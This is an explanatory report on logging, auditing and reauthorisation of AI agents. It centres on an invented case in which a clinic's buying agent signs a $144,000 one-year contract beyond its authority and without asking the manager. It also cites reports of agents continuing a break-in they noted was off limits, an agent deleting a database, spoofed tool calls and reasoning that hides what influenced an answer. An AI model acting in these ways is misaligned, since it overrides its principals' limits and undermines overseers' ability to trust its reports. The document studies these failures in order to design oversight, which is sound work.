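| Number and time | 212; November 3, 2026, 10:42:07 to 10:45:02 |
| Principal | The clinic |
| Source of authority | Purchasing manager's instruction of October 1, version 2 |
| Scope at that moment | Gloves and syringes; $40,000 in new commitments, of which $11,200 used; ends December 31 |
| Agent and model | Buying agent 1.3; the model requested and the model that answered |
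| Sub-goal dropped | Buy this month's stock |
| Sub-goal adopted | Sign a one-year contract |
| What came just before | Supplier's email offering 10 percent off for a year; copy stored |
| Stated reason | "Annual terms cut the unit price by 10 percent" |
| Plans rejected | One month's order at full price; asking the manager |
| Action | Accepted 12-month terms by email at 10:44:31; total $144,000; copy of terms stored |
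| Credential | Login for the supplier's trade account, issued October 30 |
| Approval | None for this supplier, length and amount |
| Result | Supplier's confirmation at 10:45:02 |
| Hashes | Of entry 211 and of this entry |

The clinic could prove from this entry that the agent committed it to $144,000 when only $28,800 of its allowance remained. An entry that read "10:44, email sent" would be accurate but wouldn't prove this. Zhao criticises a draft internet standard for this kind of omission, because its seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

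Records of approval must be just as precise. In Zhao's invented case, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. The email still breaks the firm's policy because the server that issues permissions has no grant covering that recipient and attachment. The clinic manager might have answered "yes" to "Switch to a cheaper supplier?", but a log that recorded only "manager approved" would make this look like consent to a year's commitment.

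The model field matters because a provider can substitute one model for another, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for coding agents with separate fields for the model requested and the model used. Both fields are optional, which seems a mistake if anyone may later need to explain a sudden change in behaviour.

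The agent's design determines how changes of sub-goal can be logged. Some systems keep their plan as an explicit list, so the surrounding program can compare the list before and after each turn and record the difference. Others leave the plan scattered through generated text, and someone has to infer changes from the agent's actions. A clinic that wants reliable records has a reason to prefer the first design.

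Log entries need more fields when sub-agents are involved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each entry identify the agent that asked for the work, the parent task, the permissions used and the outcome, and that all entries for a job share one reference number. Without these fields, the glove-buyer's log might show an order and the main agent's log a discount, with nothing to connect them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) states more generally that when several agents are involved, no single log captures the complete decision. Matching logs across companies is harder still, and Surapani and colleagues list it as an open problem.

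### How chained hashes reveal tampering

A vendor facing a claim for $104,000 might be tempted to change "12-month terms" to "3-month terms" in entry 212. A hash, which is a short code computed from a piece of data, can expose such a change. In a chained log, each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash before it and *H* is the function that computes the new hash.

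Suppose that each entry consists of one number, the length of the commitment in months, and that the function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Entries 211, 212 and 213 record commitments of 1, 12 and 1 months. Starting from zero, the hashes are:

- entry 211: 7 × 0 + 1 = 1
- entry 212: 7 × 1 + 12 = 19
- entry 213: 7 × 19 + 1 = 134, which leaves 37

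If someone changes the 12 to a 3, entry 212 should have a hash of 10, but the log still contains 19. Anyone who repeats the arithmetic will notice the mismatch. With the functions that real systems use, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

But someone who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes after the change. The hashes become 1, 10 and 71, and the altered log is consistent. To detect this, another party must already hold a copy of the original final hash, 37. For example, the vendor could send the clinic the latest hash, a few dozen characters, every evening. The clinic could also use its copy to check whether someone has cut entries off the end.

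Chaining protects only the entries in the log. Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature on a log doesn't show that the log includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true. If the agent accepts a contract by a route that the logging software doesn't cover, the contract will be missing from the log, but the chain will still be intact. The clinic can find such gaps by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. For example, if the log shows 211 orders and suppliers confirm 214, three orders are missing from the log.

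The British Post Office trusted its own records too much when it held the people who ran its branches liable for shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting system. Hundreds of them were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the English High Court found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused apparent shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could alter branch data without the branch knowing. A hash held by each branch could have exposed the hidden alterations, but it wouldn't have exposed the bugs, because the system would have produced a valid hash for the wrong figure.

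### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reason is the least reliable field in entry 212. The agent wrote that annual terms cut the price, which is true, but it might have signed for a year because the supplier wrote in an email that "most clinics choose annual".

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. When the hint presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a system, Claude disclosed it 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent.

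Both models are old, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues made the undesirable behaviour harder, so models had to work through it in writing. The models then revealed what they were doing, and could learn to hide it only with substantial help. That fits what METR found in the Hugging Face break-in, where agents planning a long attack often wrote that the company was off limits.

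An agent's stated reason is probably better evidence of why it acted when it followed a complicated plan than when it made a simple choice. An agent can sign a one-year contract because of a phrase in an email without having to work anything out, so the phrase may never appear in its reasoning.

The agent may also leave events out of the log, such as an obstacle that blocked its work. This is especially a problem for a record of sub-goals, because agents often change their plans when they hit an obstacle. The clinic's agent looked for a new supplier because the old one had run out, and PocketOS's agent deleted a database after a credential didn't match. If the log omits the obstacle, the new sub-goal will look arbitrary, or the manager may take it for part of the original plan.

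An agent's account of its own actions can be false. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the Hugging Face incident that found "tool-call spoofing", or faked uses of tools, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Courts accept a purchasing manager's explanation as evidence even though people also give reasons that didn't move them, but a court can question the manager and compare the answers with what colleagues remember. The clinic can test its agent's explanation in a different way, by running the software again. Suppose it restores the agent's position at 10:42 and runs it 20 times with the discount and 20 times without. If the agent signs for a year in 17 runs with the discount and 2 without, the discount clearly mattered. If the figures are 17 and 16, the stated reason is probably wrong.

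This test would also let the clinic tell a refused patient what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the EU court suggested. The test requires the exact model, its settings and all the input it was given, so the log has to preserve them or record where they are. If the provider has retired the model, the clinic can't run the test.

### Which fields should come from outside the agent

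The agent shouldn't fill in a field of the record that another system can supply. The clinic's authorisation system stores who gave the instruction, which version applied and how much of the budget remained. The service that issues logins can record which login the agent used. Approvals should come from the system where the manager gives them, together with the text the manager saw.

The clinic can rely on its mail server, its bank and the supplier for records of the action and its result. The program that calls the model can record which model answered and copy any change in an explicit plan. A separate logging service should add the time and the hashes, and the agent should have no permission to edit the service's files.

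Only the agent can supply the stated reason and the rejected plans, so the log should label them as the agent's own account. They are still worth keeping, partly because they can be used against whoever relies on the agent. The entry for November 3 lists "asking the manager" as a rejected plan, so the vendor would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the question.

A log kept outside the agent may still not be independent. If the vendor runs both the agent and the logging service, a clinic suing the vendor would have to rely on the vendor's own evidence. If the agent runs on the clinic's computer, the vendor could object that the clinic controls the evidence. *Right to History* (2026) observes that the AI Act's logging duty assumes a provider controls the log, whereas someone running an agent on personal hardware is provider, user and overseer at once. The supplier's confirmation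 is more persuasive than either side's log because the supplier has no stake in their dispute.

### Privacy, volume and cost

A complete log can itself be dangerous. The log a hospital keeps to prove that its agent handled patients' records properly may contain a second copy of those records. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a log that "contains the data it aims to protect".

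The hospital can reduce the risk by keeping personal details in a separate store and putting only their hashes in the log. A hash of a patient's name offers little protection, since anyone with a list of likely names can compute the hash of each and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing it prevents this. When the hospital no longer needs the details, it can delete the name and the random number, and the chain stays intact because the hash stays in the log. After that, nobody can use the log to find out which patient the entry concerned.

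The log is easier to store than to read. Suppose the clinic's agent calls its model 200 times a day and the log keeps 200 kilobytes of text for each call. That comes to 40 megabytes a day, or 3.6 gigabytes in a 90-day quarter, which an ordinary laptop could hold. At 30 seconds for each of the 18,000 calls, someone would need 150 hours to read it.

Entries for changed sub-goals make the rest of the log usable. If the agent changes its sub-goals 40 times in the quarter, the manager can read those entries in 20 minutes and open the full text only where something looks wrong. The clinic could delete the full text after six months, once it has checked the quarter's spending, and keep the entries about sub-goals, contracts and approvals for six years. It would have to keep the full text for entry 212, because without it nobody could run the agent again to test why it signed.

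## When the system must come back for fresh authority

The November 3 log entry lists "asking the manager" among the plans the clinic's agent rejected. The clinic could have taken that choice away by requiring reauthorisation, which is fresh approval a system must obtain before it continues or goes further.

Reauthorisation requires a person to approve an act before the agent takes it. Supervision is weaker, because a person watches the agent but it carries on unless they step in. If the manager is at lunch when the supplier's offer arrives, a supervised agent signs the one-year contract, while an agent that needs reauthorisation waits. Ratification comes after the act, when the manager may have to pay $9,000 to get out of the contract.

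### What should trigger a request

The manager can't usefully approve every step, so the clinic has to choose events that make the agent stop and ask.

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of sub-goal | Signing for a year when the task was to buy a month's stock | A contract that the agent describes as "buying gloves" |
| Access not yet held | Seeking a login to the purchasing portal | A login the agent already has that can do more than anyone realised |
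| An irreversible act | A non-refundable payment | A deletion that is permanent only because the backup has gone too |
| A new counterparty | Opening a trade account | New terms from an existing supplier |
| A sum | One order for $12,000 | Three orders for $4,000 |
| Elapsed time | An October instruction that no longer suits November | Anything that goes wrong between two reviews |
| A replaced model | A switch from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | The same model following a new note in its memory |

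Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add a change in the phase of the task as a trigger. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to releasing it has the same model and tools as before, but its next action can affect customers. The clinic's agent also changes phase when it stops comparing offers and accepts one. They would also watch for changes to the safeguards, since an agent that can edit the approval rule could remove the requirement for approval.

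Elapsed time is the crudest trigger for renewing authority, but it works even when nothing visible has changed. Trading firms reassess their systems yearly, but an agent with a three-month task needs a shorter interval.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Let *p* be the chance that a step is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L* × *d*, so it is worthwhile when

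*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose 2 percent of the agent's steps are wrong, the manager catches half of the wrong ones, and each request costs $10 in time and delay. The agent should then ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $10 / (0.02 × 0.5) = $1,000. If the manager is tired and catches only 10 percent, the threshold rises to $5,000.

A higher threshold doesn't make the steps below it safer. A $4,000 mistake still costs $4,000. The formula only implies that asking this particular reviewer is a poor way to prevent it, so the clinic would do better to find another reviewer or set a hard limit.

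*L* is the loss from a mistake, which may be much less than the price. If a supplier takes back unopened gloves for a 20 percent fee, a mistaken $5,000 order costs the clinic about $1,000. Returnable orders would therefore need the manager's approval above $5,000, and non-refundable orders above $1,000.

The triggers in the table are rough signs that *p* or *L* is high. For example, if one in ten first orders from an unknown supplier goes wrong, the threshold falls to $200, so the agent should ask about nearly all such orders.

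### Why more requests can protect less

A reviewer's chance of catching a mistake depends partly on how many requests they have already seen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

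Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in a day and five are wrong. If it asks about the ten riskiest steps, and these include four of the five mistakes, a reviewer who catches 17 percent will stop 0.68 mistakes on average. If it asks about all 100, the reviewer might catch 17 percent in the first half of the day and 5 percent in the second. With the mistakes spread evenly, the reviewer would then stop 0.55 on average, despite answering ten times as many requests.

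The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a manager spending the clinic's money. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaces most approval requests with a separate AI model, called a classifier. That classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Ordinary use also suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but they approve 97 percent of its permission requests, up from the 93 percent reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless, and some of the rejections are surely about taste and not danger. Still, the difference is a reason to ask the clinic's manager about a new sub-goal, such as committing for a year, before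 the agent breaks it into emails and forms.

People who get too many requests also find ways to avoid them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear (some reports involved both). The study only covered cases that ended in damage, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

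Experienced users tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which they let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. According to figures on the website jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from about 20 percent of sessions among new users to over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 percent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that part of the shift may only reflect users changing the default settings. This shift may also be sensible for a programmer who watches the code appear, but the clinic's manager has other work to do and won't be watching.

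Fatigue creates a legal problem too, because repeated acceptance can widen an agent's authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not a stable preference. If the manager has clicked "yes" to thinner gloves six times, a vendor could argue that the clinic has adopted a policy. The clinic can prevent this by stating in the original grant that each approval covers one act and sets no precedent.

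### What the reviewer needs to see

A request for approval can also be inadequate because it leaves out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

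They had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

- With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the bad requests.
- With the exact details of the action as well, they approved 43.3 percent.
- With the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps added, they approved 32.5 percent.
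- With the same facts rearranged around a statement of the combined consequence, they approved 24.2 percent.

The extra information helped a lot, but the gain from rearranging it is uncertain because the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. The rearranged display didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each display.

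Volunteers who saw the consequence statement also refused 14 percent of legitimate requests. If a wrong refusal costs the clinic $50, these refusals add about $7 to the average cost of asking and raise the threshold from $1,000 to about $1,700.

Standing rules, meant to spare people from deciding each case, protected them less well than case-by-case decisions in an experiment reported by Yan (2026) in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day in a study that took them about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these, about 20 percentage points more than those who had first written rules for spending,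 sending, deleting and reading private data. The rule-writers had chosen "ask me" for 81 percent of their rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions.

Those actions were legally authorised, because someone who knowingly agrees to a lounge pass has authorised it. The result matters because people agreed in the moment to things their original request hadn't covered. If the manager is sure in October that the clinic shouldn't sign annual contracts, the rule should be "never", because under a rule of "ask" a discount might persuade the manager to sign one in November.

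### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Governments relied on human reviewers well before AI agents existed. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that most research contradicted the policies' assumption that people could do this reliably. He also argued that the policies made bad systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to junior staff.

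Later experiments support his first point. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés using simulated AI models that favoured certain races. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports that people in such studies followed biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. These participants were judging job and loan applicants, which is harder than spotting an obviously dangerous command, but nobody caught many such commands either.

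Article 14 of the AI Act nevertheless depends on human overseers. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. According to European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, overseers must be in a position to:

1. understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
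3. interpret the output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse it;
5. stop the system safely.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one doesn't apply to the listed uses until December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Most of what the article requires is supervision. It requires approval before an act only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. A hospital could train an official and install a stop button, and its agent could still keep adopting new sub-goals without approval.

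The provision on automation bias is especially weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it only requires providers to enable awareness, although some of the causes lie in the organisation that uses the system. A provider can display a warning, but it can't stop a hospital from giving one official 900 files. They add that a breach would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and 86 percent still approved the dangerous command. Nobody had warned them about automation bias, so this doesn't test Article 14 directly, but it is a poor sign for a safeguard that works by making people more alert.

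A patient's lawyer could stress the word "effectively" and argue that overseers who catch one dangerous act in seven aren't overseeing the system effectively. The provider could answer that the article only requires that people *can* oversee the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of a clear standard for human oversight as an open problem, and courts face a similar problem with "meaningful human involvement" in data protection law.

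Green's remedy would help by requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use a system. The hospital could gather such evidence by planting known mistakes among the agent's requests. If an official caught 12 of 20, the estimate of *d* would be 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

### Three proposals from 2026

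Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose revisiting a delegation throughout the task:

1. Whoever delegates the task splits it until someone can verify the result of each part.
2. Each part goes to a suitable agent or person with a stated degree of freedom. The loosest, "open-ended delegation", lets an agent set its own sub-goals.
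3. A monitor watches for triggers such as a changed instruction, an outage, overspending, a failed check or an agent that stops responding.
4. If the failed step is reversible, the system can reassign it automatically. If it is irreversible and critical, the system must stop or call a person.
5. Agents hold standing permission for routine work. For high-stakes work they get permission only for the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate, and suspicious behaviour cancels permissions all the way down the chain.

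These triggers mostly respond to signs of trouble, and the one-year contract showed none because the supplier accepted and the unit price fell. Only the budget check would have caught it. The framework also gives more freedom to agents with good reputations, though the paper concedes that an agent could build a reputation by choosing easy tasks.

Zhang and Zhang prevent a good record from having that much effect. When the principal makes the grant, it fixes a ceiling *B*, the most the agent may ever do under that grant. At any time *t*, the agent's active authority is

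*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ(proposed) ∩ *B*,

which means whatever the system proposes, minus anything outside the ceiling. The clinic might set a ceiling of $40,000, start the agent on orders of up to $1,000 and raise this to $5,000 after ten good deliveries. Active authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only on specified evidence, and no evidence can raise the ceiling. The agent may have produced the evidence itself, so the manager should choose a ceiling that the clinic could tolerate if the agent reached it on the first day.

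The grant also lists the changes to the system that don't require fresh authority, much like a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The list might include an update to the same model but not a switch to another company's model. Any change not on the list suspends the grant, even if the next order is for $10.

This fits agency law well. A purchasing manager with a perfect record still can't sign a lease unless the clinic says so. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adopts the same rule, under which only the principal, or someone else with authority over the grant, can raise the ceiling. But Zhang and Zhang assume in their proof that an outside monitor controls every relevant effect, and they haven't measured how often the design would interrupt useful work.

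Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, work at the level of the single action. For the clinic, their procedure would go like this:

1. The clinic turns its instruction into a structured record: gloves and syringes, $40,000 in new commitments, ending December 31.
2. The agent proposes one complete action, with every detail that matters filled in, such as the supplier, amount and length.
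3. A checker compares the action with the record and the clinic's policies, and looks for any evidence they require, such as the manager's approval. Missing or expired evidence counts against the action.
4. If everything passes, the system issues a grant that works once, for that action only.
5. The system checks the grant again at the moment of use. If any relevant detail has changed, the agent needs a new decision.

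The one-year contract would fail at the third step. If the manager had approved three months and the supplier then changed the offer to 12 months, the grant wouldn't cover the new offer. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one success. These tests covered a small program for financial transfers, so they support the logic but don't show that it works in a real business.

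The procedure starts after someone has written the structured record, and it can't show that the record captures what the manager meant. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) starts one step earlier, by deriving a limited certificate from the user's request. The certificate makes the interpretation of the request visible, but software may still have produced that interpretation.

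### Who decides that a sub-goal is new?

If the agent decides when it has adopted a new kind of sub-goal, the safeguard depends on the same judgement that the clinic wanted to check. The agent might sincerely classify signing a one-year contract as buying gloves more cheaply, and so never ask the clinic for fresh authority.

A second model can do the classifying. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Under its instructions, "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise." It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent.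 At the clinic, it might treat "look for savings" in the manager's email as permission for an annual contract.

Other classifiers have similar weaknesses. Yan built one that labels tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools. Five of the tools got different action labels across runs.

A rule that checks for outside effects is more reliable than one that depends on the word "new". A purchasing system can check whether a supplier is on the list, whether a commitment runs past December 31 and whether the agent is opening an account, all without information about the agent's goal. A classifier can then review what these checks don't cover, such as an email that makes a promise. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor to return "unknown" when evidence is missing, and the clinic should treat that result as a reason to ask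 for fresh authority.

The agent's own opinion is still useful if it can only add requests for fresh authority. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their authority and carried on anyway, so a program that paused any agent writing this could have stopped some of them. But an agent's note that a step is routine should never cancel a request triggered by another check.

### An approval scheme for the clinic

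The clinic can now write the approval rules into the grant of October 1. The figures are based on three assumptions: 2 percent of ordinary steps are wrong, the manager catches half of those mistakes, and each request costs $10.

| Event | What detects it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual products from a listed supplier, up to $5,000 a week | Purchasing system | The agent orders without asking |
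| More than $5,000 from one supplier in a week | Running total | The manager decides |
| A non-refundable payment above $1,000 | Order form | The manager decides |
| A different product | Product code | A nurse decides on the product |
| A new supplier, account or set of terms | Supplier list and stored terms | The manager decides |
| A new login | Login service | The manager decides, if the site's owner allows it |
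| A commitment past December 31 or above the remaining allowance | Order form | The agent may not make it; only the owners can change the grant |
| A different model | Program that calls the model | Orders under way may finish; new ones wait for the manager |
| Three blocked attempts in a row, or an "unknown" result | Classifier and monitor | The agent stops that line of work and the manager decides |
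| Thirty days since the last review | Calendar | The manager reads the changed sub-goals and renews or ends the grant |

The weekly total prevents the agent from splitting a large order into small ones. The owners decide on long commitments because the manager can't give the agent more authority than the manager has. As with the spending limits, the agent can't edit the rules and has to place every order through the form.

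Under these rules, the agent would have had to ask a nurse about the switch to thinner gloves and the manager about the trade account. It couldn't have accepted the one-year contract, but it could have reported the offer. In that report, it should quote the instruction of October 1 and explain in one sentence that the contract costs $144,000 over 12 months, while $28,800 of the allowance remains and the grant ends in December. It should also attach the terms and give the cost of cancelling.

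The owners need separate ways to refuse a single action and to refuse a whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the owners reject only this supplier's contract, the agent may reasonably bring them another supplier's annual offer next week. It should stop looking for annual contracts if the owners reject that kind of contract altogether.

The manager's approval covers only the exact action requested, works once and expires after a day. If nobody answers, the action doesn't go ahead. After four hours without an answer, the request passes to a deputy. While it waits, the agent continues with work that doesn't need approval.

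Once or twice a month, the clinic should plant a request that the manager ought to refuse, with the action disabled. A few of these tests won't give a precise value for *d*, but if the manager approves three in a row, the assumed 50 percent is probably too high. The clinic should then cut the number of requests, lower the agent's absolute spending limit, or give the job to someone with more time to read.
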